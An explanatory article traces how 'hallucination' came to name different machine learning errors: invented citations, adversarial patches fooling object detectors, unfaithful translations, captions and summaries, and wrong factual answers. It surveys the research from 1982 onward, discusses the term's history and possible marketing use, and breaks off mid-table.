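# How the word "hallucination" came to cover different machine learning failures

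## Four kinds of error that share one name

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" most often means a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. But researchers have applied the word to the output of computer programs since 1982. They have used it for mistranslations, for objects that image software reports where there are none, and for several other failures, with definitions that vary from paper to paper. These errors arise in different ways and in different kinds of software, as four documented cases show.

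### Four cases

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary he planned to send to a journal. He knew that such tools invent references, so he checked them all, but he missed one. The journal's editor questioned it, and the cited paper turned out not to exist. Topaz told this story in a Chinese-language interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), and used the Chinese word for hallucination to describe the general problem. He then led an audit of the biomedical literature. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

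In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that papers from 2025 in four large collections contained 146,932 "hallucinated citations". They counted references whose titles matched nothing in the main scholarly catalogues, then subtracted the rate of unmatched references from before chatbots, since typing errors and obscure sources also fail to match. This method gives a total but doesn't show which of the unmatched references a chatbot invented.

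A different error comes from object detectors, programs that draw boxes around the things in a picture and give each box a category and a confidence score. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) computed 60 colourful patterns, each meant to make a detector report one particular object, such as a suitcase or a person. They printed the patterns on card about ten inches across, and volunteers photographed them in public places. One widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, reported some object where the pattern was in 38% of the photographs, and the intended object in 11%. *APRICOT* describes this as making detectors "hallucinate objects that do not exist". A year earlier, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) reported preliminary success with stickers that made a detector report stop signs where there were none.

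Another kind of error is the plain wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The paper defines hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods", which covers all three answers.

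The last case is a translation. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system only on medical text and then tested it on other kinds of text. For a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it", the system produced "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment" and included a reference to section 5.2. Müller and colleagues call a translation a hallucination if it is at least partly fluent but does not convey the content of its source. They found hallucinations in 35% of the translations of non-medical text, against 2% for medical text. One of the three researchers was the only judge, and rated 100 sentences from each kind of text. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, got nearly the same figures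 with two German speakers as judges, so the gap seems reliable for systems of that type.

This may not hold for later models. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) tested models trained on over seven billion sentence pairs from the web and found that they did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text than on Wikipedia text.

### How a language model produces text

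Chatbots run on language models. A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as simply a probability distribution over sequences of them. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it:

$$D(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} D(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

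To write, the software computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one (usually a likely one), adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", it spreads the probability over many possible dates and prints one of them.

The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the text in a very large collection. During post-training, developers adjust it further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The model keeps patterns from its training text but does not look passages up in it. As *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, puts it, models "do not access that data exactly". The model therefore produces a reference the same way it produces any other sentence, with likely surnames, a likely title and a likely year, and nothing in the basic procedure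 checks that the paper exists. Prominent names are likely ones, which is consistent with the invented references that Zhao and colleagues studied. Where those references named real scientists, the scientists had published 68.8% more than those in comparable genuine references.

Neural translation systems work in much the same way, except that the probabilities also depend on the source sentence. Müller and colleagues point out that nothing forces such a system to cover everything in that sentence. If the sentence is unlike anything in training, the system can in effect ignore it and continue in the style it learned from its training data, in this case medical documents. Wang and Sennrich measured something close to this. When their system translated non-medical text, it gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability than a random medical sentence for only the first few tokens.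 After that, the two probabilities were about the same.

### Terms for telling the errors apart

To call an output wrong, people need something to check it against, called a *reference*. It may be a source document, an image, the facts of the world or the state of an environment, such as the files on a computer that a model is operating. The choice of reference can determine whether an output counts as wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

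*Retrieval* means fetching outside documents and supplying them to the model when it answers. This gives the model better material but also adds a second reference that may disagree with the first. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, which the user describes as a place on the American east coast. According to the retrieved article, Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers "Freedstadt" anyway. Liu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because they assume that retrieved documents outrank whatever else the model has been told.

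Two terms concern the input. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Examples include the printed patches and digital images with changes too slight for people to notice. Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* likens such images to "optical illusions for machines". *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in use. It can happen without an attacker, for example when a system trained only on medical German is given everyday German. Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018) describes a more extreme example, in which people typed random vowels or repeated a single Japanese character into Google Translate and got back sentences that almost made sense.

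*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A language model's "confidence" can mean either the probability it assigns to an answer or the certainty its wording conveys, and the two can differ. *Abstention* is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. DeepSeek-V3 could have abstained in the birthday test, and the instruction strongly implied that it should.

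### Output, input and confidence

The common labels describe different things. "Fabrication" describes an output in which the named paper, quotation or court case does not exist. The label does not specify what the user typed or how confident the model was. "Adversarial input" and "distribution shift" describe the input. Strictly speaking, neither names an error, since a model may handle a strange input well, as Faster R-CNN did when it reported nothing at most of the patches. "Miscalibration" describes a relation between confidence and accuracy over many answers, so no single answer can establish it, and correct answers count towards it too. A forecaster who is right nine times in ten when saying 60% is also badly calibrated.

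The table sorts the four cases by these questions.

| Case | Reference | Input | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent paper (Topaz) | The record of published papers | An ordinary request to polish a text | Looked like any genuine reference; nobody measured a probability |
| Object reported at a printed patch (Braunegg and colleagues) | The scene in the photograph | Adversarial | Scores above 0.30, spread much like those of the detector's other reports |
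| Wrong birthday (Kalai and colleagues) | The facts of the world | An ordinary question, with an invitation to abstain | A bare date each time, but a different one on each attempt |
| Unrelated translation (Müller and colleagues) | The German sentence | Shifted: everyday text, medical training | Fluent, with no sign of doubt in the wording |

Most of the errors fit more than one label. The translation is an unfaithful output because its source does not support it, and distribution shift is probably the cause. The object at the patch is invented, and an adversarial input caused the error. Distribution shift may also be involved, since ordinary photographs rarely contain garish printed patterns and some of the defences that Braunegg and colleagues tried flag the patch as an anomaly.

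The birthday is a factual error, meaning a false claim about the world, but it is hardly a fabrication, because 15 June is a real date. Kalai and colleagues asked three models a similar question, what the title of Kalai's dissertation was. All three gave a wrong title, and two also named the wrong university. Those answers are both factual errors and fabrications.

Fabrication can depend on the input too. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that no model produced citations unless the prompt called for them. Topaz's experience seems slightly inconsistent with this, since he had asked for polishing. But his text was a scholarly commentary that already had references, which may have prompted the model to produce citations.

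Confidence is the hardest column to fill in because a model's wording can sound more certain than its probabilities are. If a model has no information about somebody's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but any date it prints is almost certainly wrong. Printing only the date misleads the reader, whereas "I don't know" would have been true. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, which suggests that its probabilities were similarly spread out, though three attempts are weak evidence. "A wrong date with full confidence" is therefore a fair description of the wording but may not describe the model's probabilities well.

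Journalists have stretched the word further. In March 2018 WIRED wrote of "sabotage by hallucination" in an article on adversarial attacks, and its examples included stop signs that stickers had made invisible to software. *The 'weird events' that make machines hallucinate* (Geddes, 2018) used the word for the same kind of failure. Overlooking a stop sign is not hallucination in any ordinary sense, and is close to the reverse of reporting an object that is absent.

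The distinction matters because these four errors need different repairs. A search of a library catalogue would have exposed Topaz's false reference, but it would not detect a printed patch. Braunegg and colleagues trained a separate detector for those patches. Wang and Sennrich reduced their translation system's rate of hallucination on unfamiliar text from 33% to 26%, in their better set-up, by changing how they trained it. For the birthday error, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests of language models score "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

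Even a technique for detecting false statements may catch only some of them. Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* describes one that looks for inconsistencies between several answers to the same question. It would probably have flagged the three birthdays, but Sebastian Farquhar, one of its developers, says it does not work when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

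Some researchers conclude that the word now covers too much. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) write in *HalluWorld* that misreading a fact, misremembering an earlier decision and trusting misinformation go by the same term but are different failures that need different remedies. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mike Caulfield, a specialist in checking online information, who finds the term "nearly worthless" now that people use it for any mistake a model makes.

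Several of the same people also make the opposite case. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, by Liu and colleagues, argues that all these errors have a common structure, a claim that is false by some reference, and that a shared definition would require researchers to state which reference they mean. At present, the paper says, it is hard to know what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% measures, or whether the gain would carry over to another setting. Does using one name for all these errors help or hinder the search for remedies?

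## Early uses in text summarising and image processing, 1982 to 2015

Researchers working on text and researchers working on images separately began using the word "hallucination" in the 1980s. Text researchers used it from the start to mean a mistake, while image-processing researchers used it for a technique and everything the technique produced.

### The hallucination of matches

John Tait's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts* (December 1982), contains the earliest known use of the word, in a criticism of a program called FRUMP. Gerald DeJong had built FRUMP at Yale to skim and summarise stories from a news agency's wire, and described it in *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979). An earlier Yale program was designed to account for every event in a story and could take a quarter of an hour over one paragraph. FRUMP was much faster because it searched only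 for details it had predicted.

FRUMP's expectations came from 48 templates, which DeJong called sketchy scripts, each listing what usually happens in a type of event, such as an earthquake, kidnapping or strike. The one for demonstrations had six entries: the demonstrators arrive, they march, the police arrive, the demonstrators put their views to their target, they attack the target, and they attack the police. FRUMP chose a template when a phrase in the story named the event or the story described something central to it. A template could also bring in another for an event that often follows, such as an arrest after a robbery.

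One part of the program then predicted what the story should contain, and another part searched for it. The program gave ambiguous words whichever meaning fitted the prediction, so in a report of a battle it interpreted "fired" as shooting, not dismissal. Rules could fill gaps in the story. Given "Vance flew to South Africa", FRUMP filled in his home country as the starting point. It skipped any passage that matched no prediction.

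This works well if the template is the right one. In DeJong's example of a wrong template, a story reports that the National Safety Council has released figures on the chance of dying in a car accident. If FRUMP has no template for official reports, the words "automobile accident" trigger the template for road accidents, and FRUMP searches the rest of the story for details of a crash. If something in the story happens to fit, the summary may describe an accident that never took place.

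DeJong thought this tolerable. He argued that the fault lay in a missing template, not in the design, and that a wrong template would very likely match nothing, so FRUMP would ignore the story. He also tested FRUMP on the news wire for 24 hours on 5 April 1979, when 368 stories arrived. It had a suitable template for only 29. It handled 11 stories correctly, got a detail wrong in two more, and misread another nine, which DeJong called "false alarms". He attributed seven of the nine to missing templates.

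DeJong's expectation was partly right, since FRUMP skipped nearly all the stories for which it had no template. But nine of its 22 summaries would have misled somebody who read only the summaries. The exact proportion doesn't mean much, because these figures come from a single day with unusually few stories of the kind FRUMP could handle.

Tait called the problem "the hallucination of matches". *Why “Hallucination”?*, Joshua Pearson's 2024 essay on the history of the term, quotes Tait's explanation that FRUMP had seen in the story "a text which fits its expectations", whatever the story really said. The reference here is the input text, and a false match is an unfaithful output. Tait's main complaint was that FRUMP made such errors "without leaving any indication that it has had difficulty processing the text". He thought it would probably be better for the program to produce nothing and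 indicate that it could not cope. Some four decades later, Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests of chatbots should reward this kind of abstention.

Tait also built an alternative, Scrabble, and explained how it chose its templates in a conference paper, *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*. In his three-sentence example, Jack picks a can of tuna off the shelf, puts it in his basket, then pays for it and goes home. The word "tuna" calls up templates for restaurants, supermarkets and cooking at home. Scrabble drops a template once the statements it failed to predict outnumber those it predicted. The restaurant template doesn't predict the first sentence, so Scrabble drops it immediately. The home-cooking template predicts the first sentence but not the second or third, so Scrabble drops it after the third, leaving only the supermarket template.

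Scrabble therefore treated text that FRUMP would have skipped as evidence against a template. It also included unexpected material in its summaries, because Tait believed that the unexpected part of a story was likely to be the most important. He judged Scrabble much less likely than some earlier systems to produce misleading summaries. He illustrated its performance with example texts, which are weaker evidence than an error count like DeJong's.

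### Fingerprints and faces

The first known use in image processing is in another doctoral thesis, Eric Mjolsness's *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (1986). Mjolsness wanted to clean up images of fingerprints. Writers date the thesis to either 1985 or 1986 because Mjolsness submitted it to the California Institute of Technology on 2 September 1985, but the title page gives 1986 as the year of the degree.

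To match two fingerprints, a computer compares the points where ridges branch or end. Sweat pores leave holes in the ridges, and stray marks bridge the gaps between them, so a raw image contains many false branches and endings. Mjolsness tried to remove these with a network of simple units, each with the value +1 or −1. The units repeatedly update their values by the rule

$$s_i' = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_j T_{ij}\,s_j - h_i\Big)$$

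where $T_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $h_i$ is a threshold. Each unit in effect takes a weighted vote of the others. With suitable connections, the network settles into a pattern that no longer changes. Mjolsness aimed to choose connections whose stable patterns would be clean stripes, like the ridges of a fingerprint.

He planned the work in two stages. The network would first learn to turn random input into clean patterns resembling fingerprints, a stage he called "hallucination". He would then modify the network to turn a real, noisy print into a clean print close to it. The second stage worked on idealized one-dimensional slices of fingerprints, but he did not achieve a satisfactory network for whole images.

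A network of this kind is working as intended when it hallucinates in Mjolsness's sense. The first stage was supposed to produce fingerprints that belonged to nobody. Only the second stage would have a reference, the real finger. An invented ridge ending could do harm there, because about twelve such points are enough to establish a match.

The word became well known in the field through work on faces at Carnegie Mellon University. In their technical report *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade set out to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance pictures. Their conference paper of the same name (2000) explains the method.

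Suppose that a camera records a face at 24 by 32 pixels and the user wants it at 96 by 128. Each pixel in the small image is roughly the average of a block of 16 in the large one. Many different large images have the same averages, so the small image cannot determine which is right. Baker and Kanade chose the most probable one:

$$\hat{G}_0 = \arg\min_{G_0}\big(-\ln \Pr[G_k \mid G_0] - \ln \Pr[G_0]\big)$$

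Here $G_k$ is the small image and $G_0$ a candidate for the large one. The first term is low if shrinking the candidate gives back the small image. The second is low if the candidate has the kind of detail that faces have. To estimate that detail, the method uses a stock of sharp photographs:

1. Baker and Kanade took 596 photographs of 278 people and aligned them by hand, using the eyes and the tip of the nose, so that each feature was always in about the same place.
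2. For each pixel of the large image, the program compares the coarse pattern of light and dark at that place in the input with the pattern at the same place in every photograph, and picks the closest.
3. It copies the fine changes in brightness at that pixel from the chosen photograph.
4. It computes the image that best fits both the averages in the input and the copied detail.

The method chooses separately for each pixel, so an eyebrow may come from one person and a lip from another. Baker and Kanade wrote that "the additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", and they meant all of them, including the accurate ones.

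They tested the method on 100 of the faces, leaving each test image out of the stock, and compared it with a standard form of interpolation, which fills in new pixels smoothly from their neighbours. Once the stock had grown to around 5,000 samples, including slightly shifted copies of the photographs, the new method had a smaller error than interpolation on almost every face. It did worse than interpolation on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, as one would expect of a program that adds facial detail to any image it receives. FRUMP had similar trouble with stories that lacked a template.

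Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the process added "no new information". The extra detail came from photographs of other people, so it could make the picture look more like a face without revealing more about the person in it. Yet they saw an advantage in making someone who viewed the enlarged picture "much more confident" about whether they had met the person before. They had not yet tested whether the method improved recognition. If it raised confidence but not accuracy, witnesses who saw the enlarged picture would be worse calibrated.

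Later papers kept the name for the method. Baker and Kanade (2002), in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, called it "a hallucination or recogstruction algorithm", where the second word blends "recognition" and "reconstruction". In 2004 Mo, Lewis and Neumann, in *Face Inpainting with Local Linear Representations*, used "hallucinating faces" as a label for the work of several groups. Researchers still call this task "face hallucination".

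### From technique to fault

Text researchers continued to use the word for errors. In the 2000s, some described hallucination as a failure of statistical machine translation systems, which preceded neural ones and chose translations using probabilities estimated from existing translations.

By 2015, the word also named a fault in work on images. Saurabh Gupta and Jitendra Malik identified hallucinations that year in visual semantic role labelling, in which a program must work out what somebody in a picture is doing and which objects are involved, such as the horse a person is riding. Baker and Kanade's program was meant to add plausible detail, but a program doing this task should report only what the picture shows, so adding a plausible horse is an error.

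Andrej Karpathy's use of the word, in a blog post of the same year, is harder to classify. He had trained a recurrent neural network, an earlier type of language model than those behind today's chatbots, and wrote that it could "hallucinate" text. According to the linguist Ben Zimmer, whom Pearson quotes, the examples included plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. Although a web address that leads nowhere is a fabrication, Karpathy was demonstrating how well the network could imitate its training text and had not asked it for working addresses. In that respect its output was closer to Mjolsness's fingerprints than to FRUMP's summaries. Soon afterwards, researchers on neural translation used the word unambiguously for an error, a translation unrelated to its source.

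### Did the term begin as marketing?

Karpathy later became a founding member of OpenAI, and Zimmer traces the term from Karpathy's post to a 2018 paper by researchers working with Google. This history fits many critics' suspicion that the industry chose a flattering word for its products' mistakes. The writer Naomi Klein argues that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI chose "hallucination" because it lets them admit that the machines are fallible while feeding the myth that the machines have minds.

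Pearson shares Klein's distrust of the industry but rejects the idea that the word began as marketing. Tait and Mjolsness used it decades before companies were selling chatbots, as Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had already noted, and Tait used it to criticize a program. Pearson went back to these early works and found that computer scientists had coined the term twice, once for text and once for images. The more recent evidence also fits the marketing explanation poorly. Karpathy wrote his post in May 2015, before OpenAI was founded that December. The 2018 paper warned that hallucinations could make users lose trust in a translation system or give them false confidence in "a very incorrect translation".

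The dates settle who coined the word, but they do not fully refute Klein. In the words Pearson quotes, Klein is describing what the industry "settled on", and a company can adopt an old term because it is convenient. Pearson accepts that the word has helped people who exaggerate what AI can do. Showing that companies preferred it for that reason would require evidence about their choices after chatbots became popular, which theses from the 1980s cannot provide.

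Pearson makes a good case that the term was coined repeatedly, but it rests partly on the absence of citations. He found no direct citation of Mjolsness in Baker and Kanade's 1999 report, though they may have picked up the word in conversation. Karpathy is the least certain case of independent coinage, because he was then a doctoral student in computer vision and may well have known how researchers in that field used the word. There could also be an older source. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* (2023) traces the term's first popularity to models of biological neurons in the 1970s, but names no work from that decade.

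Several people could easily have chosen the word independently, because English already had both meanings. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* explains that in the sixteenth century to "hallucinate" meant to blunder or be misled. In 1646 the physician Thomas Browne used "hallucination" for sight that receives its objects "erroneously", which is close to Tait's complaint that FRUMP misread a real wire story. The later medical sense, an apparent perception of something when nothing is there, better describes Mjolsness's network, which drew fingerprints from random noise.

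## Output that departs from its source: captions, translations and summaries

Tait complained that FRUMP reported events that were not in the news story. Such output is *unfaithful*, meaning it makes at least one claim that its source contradicts or does not support. Suppose a notice reads "The shop opens at nine". The summary "The shop opens at ten" contradicts the notice. "The Leeds shop opens at nine" is also unfaithful, even if the shop really is in Leeds, because the notice does not mention the town. Paraphrases and safe inferences are faithful, and leaving something out does not make a summary unfaithful.

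Between 2017 and 2020, researchers working on captions, translations and summaries began using "hallucination" for output that was unfaithful to its source. A 2017 paper by Sam Wiseman, Stuart Shieber and Alexander Rush, on programs that turn data into documents, is among the earliest that later authors cite for this use. But the three fields differed on how unfaithful an output had to be to count as a hallucination.

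### Captions

A captioning program writes a sentence about a picture. In 2018 one such program described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although it showed no bench. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used this example to introduce a pair of measures called CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance:

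$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{number of mentioned objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with an absent object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

Suppose the woman also had a handbag and the caption mentioned it. The caption would then name four objects (woman, handbag, phone and bench), one of them absent, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> would be 1/4, or 25%. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> would be 100%, because the only caption contains an absent object. If nine more captions named 26 objects between them, all present, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> would fall to 1/30, about 3%, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> to 1/10.

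Rohrbach and colleagues established which objects a picture showed by combining object labels in 80 categories with captions written by people, both from MSCOCO, a standard collection of photographs. They used both because the labels covered dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and because people often leave objects out of captions. CHAIR covers only objects in those 80 categories, so a caption with the wrong colour or action can still get a perfect score of zero.

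On the standard test pictures, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture, depending on the program and its training. For almost every program, the most common such object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top".

This suggested that the programs were relying on which words usually go together. To test this, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One program had captioned a picture "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

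Researchers removed parts of one captioning program, TopDown, step by step. The versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the language model also predicted, while those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the image model's. This is reasonable evidence that word patterns learned from text can override what the image shows. However, it comes from five versions of a single program, and the influence of language is hard to separate completely from that of the image, because objects that appear together in sentences also tend to appear together in photographs.

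The standard quality scores often did not reflect the problem. They measure how closely a caption resembles captions people wrote for the same picture. CIDEr, one of these scores, was 0.87 for the caption with the invented bench but only 0.54 for another program's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone". Programs with better scores usually named fewer absent objects, but training a program to raise its score could make it name more. When developers trained TopDown to maximise CIDEr, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

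A different training method had the opposite effect. It rewarded a program for writing captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. This cut the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture from 10.7% to 8.2%, but CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3. Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions of 500 pictures. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised the correlation with those ratings slightly, from 0.28 to 0.32.

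### Translations

In the same year, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material", a much more severe failure than one invented bench in a caption. Later papers usually cite the work as Lee and colleagues, after another author, Katherine Lee.

They triggered the failure by making a small change to the input:

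1. The system translates a sentence, and the researchers score the result against a human translation. They keep the sentence only if the score is above 0.09.
2. They insert one extra token, for example a common word at the beginning, and the system translates the sentence again.
3. They score the new translation against the system's first one. A score below 0.01 means that the two have almost no words in common, and counts as a hallucination.

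The score is a modified form of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two translations:

$$\text{adjusted BLEU} = b \cdot p_1^{0.8} \cdot p_2^{0.2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the text it is compared with, $p_2$ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and $b$ lowers the score of translations that are too short. The weights are those in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which reused the method. A translation that shares half its words and a quarter of its word pairs with the human version would score about 0.44, so 0.09 is a low threshold for an acceptable translation.

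According to *Hallucination*, a blog post that summarises the paper, the researchers could trigger hallucinations in 73% of German test sentences when the system simply took the most likely token at each step, and in 48% when it used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations going and chooses among them. A small Transformer, the design that most later language models use, averaged 15%. But the researchers tried inserting some 300 tokens in several positions, so the rates measure how many sentences somebody could break by searching for a harmful insertion, not how often a system would fail in ordinary use.

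Agarwal and colleagues significantly reduced the frequency of hallucinations by adding altered sentences to the training data. According to the blog, this protected the system mainly against the kinds of insertion used in training.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, separated these triggered cases from "natural" hallucinations, which occur on unaltered input. They divided natural hallucinations into two types. A *detached* translation is fluent but unrelated to its source. For example, a German sentence about more rigorous controls became a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An *oscillatory* translation repeats itself. For instance, a sentence about producing 30 million pizzas became a string of near-identical phrases about the United States.

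Raunak and colleagues proposed a different cause for each group. They suspected that triggered hallucinations came from sentences the system had memorised, and measured memorisation by the difference

$$\text{mem}(i) = \overline{M}_{\text{with } i} - \overline{M}_{\text{without } i}$$

where $\overline{M}$ is the average score for translating sentence $i$, first among systems that had $i$ in their training data and then among systems that did not. They trained ten systems on random parts of the data to estimate it. Then they inserted common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others. At least one insertion triggered a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and in only one of the others. The gap shrank to eight against four when they counted only word-perfect translations in measuring memorisation, so its size depends heavily on the measure.

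They attributed natural hallucinations to training data in which the two halves of a pair do not match. To test this, they added about 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 ordinary ones. In one version, each of 21 German sentences appeared a thousand times, each time with a different, unrelated English sentence. The system trained on this data produced oscillatory translations of 16 of the 21. In another version, 21 English sentences each appeared a thousand times with unrelated German ones. When that system was given 21 German sentences it had not seen, it translated eight of them by copying an English sentence from its training data. A system trained without the added pairs did neither. This shows that mismatched data can cause natural hallucinations, but not how often it does so in practice. The system that produced oscillatory translations also scored slightly higher on an ordinary test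 than the one trained without the added pairs (34.0 BLEU against 33.7), so the standard score would not have revealed the problem.

Wang and Sennrich had earlier attributed hallucinations partly to exposure bias. In training, a translation system predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it predicts from the words it has already produced, so an early mistake can lead to others. They studied this in text from outside the training domain.

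Natural hallucinations are rare in clean, familiar text, which makes them hard to study. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) used several detection methods to pick 3,415 translations, most of them suspicious, from about 1.3 million German–English translations. Professional translators judged 2,048 of these correct, found lesser errors in 1,073 and classed 294 as hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 86 were oscillatory, 118 were fully detached and 90 were "strongly detached", a category Guerreiro and colleagues added for translations that keep some link to the source. For example, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a statement that "the hotel" was in the centre of Stockholm.

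The best practical detector was also the simplest. It used the average log-probability that the system had given to the tokens of its own translation:

$$\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the translation and $q_j$ is the probability that the system gave to token $j$, in the light of the source sentence and the tokens before it. A low value was a good sign of a hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues then had the system produce ten alternatives to each of 200 flagged translations, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and kept the alternative that a quality-scoring program rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the rate of hallucination fell to a third. They concluded that most hallucinations were "bad luck" in generation and not a deep defect, although the fully detached ones were harder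 to repair. This was one language pair and one fairly small system, and the following year Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) still described progress in reducing such errors as very limited.

By then, triggered hallucinations seemed much less of a threat. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, also led by Guerreiro, reports that spelling mistakes, wrong capitals and inserted words triggered them less than 0.3% of the time on average, and almost never in languages with plenty of training data. Part of the fall from 73% must come from the milder test, which did not search through hundreds of insertions. Natural hallucinations were a bigger problem in languages with little training data, with rates well over 10% for some language pairs.

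### Summaries

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if even one word of it lacked support in the article being summarized. They called hallucinations *intrinsic* if they misrepresented material from the article and *extrinsic* if they added material from outside it.

Their main example was a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and was likely to face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One program called Khan a "former London mayor". The name and the office both appear in the article, but the article does not say that Khan had held the office, so the error is intrinsic. Another program wrote of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" is extrinsic because it does not appear in the article. The election year, "2016", which one program supplied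 correctly, is also extrinsic.

Maynez and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by programs and one by the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. A summary counted as containing unsupported words only if all three marked at least one word in common, which makes the following percentages fairly conservative.

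| Author of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TCONVS2S, which also uses the article's topics | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TRANS2S, a Transformer | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BERTS2S, a Transformer pretrained on other text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' sentences introduced the articles and often contained facts that the articles did not repeat. The figures for the journalists count these facts as hallucinations under the definition, even though Maynez and colleagues presumed that they were true. The programs had learned from such sentences and could be expected to add material too, but their additions were mostly wrong. BERTS2S added outside material in 64.1% of its summaries, and all three annotators accepted the summary as true in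 only 6.6%. Maynez and colleagues were willing to allow true additions, but acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this.

As with captions, the standard scores did not measure faithfulness well. ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary, had a correlation of at most 0.20 with the annotators' judgements. An entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another, did better at 0.43. Using it to choose among the four programs' summaries raised the share of faithful ones from the 26.9% of BERTS2S alone to 31.5%. Maynez and colleagues warned that a program could easily score well on this measure by copying the article's first sentence, which always follows from the article.

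*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method for correcting summaries by replacing names that don't appear in the article with names that do. If the article doesn't contain the right name, the method may insert a wrong one, turning an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one.

### How the three uses compare

| Output | Source | What counted | Causes proposed | Remedies tried |
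|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | The picture | Any absent object in 80 categories | Language habits; misreading the picture | Rewarding captions that resemble people's |
| Translations | The original sentence | Largely unrelated or repetitive text | Memorised sentences; mismatched training pairs; exposure bias | Training on altered sentences; replacing improbable translations |
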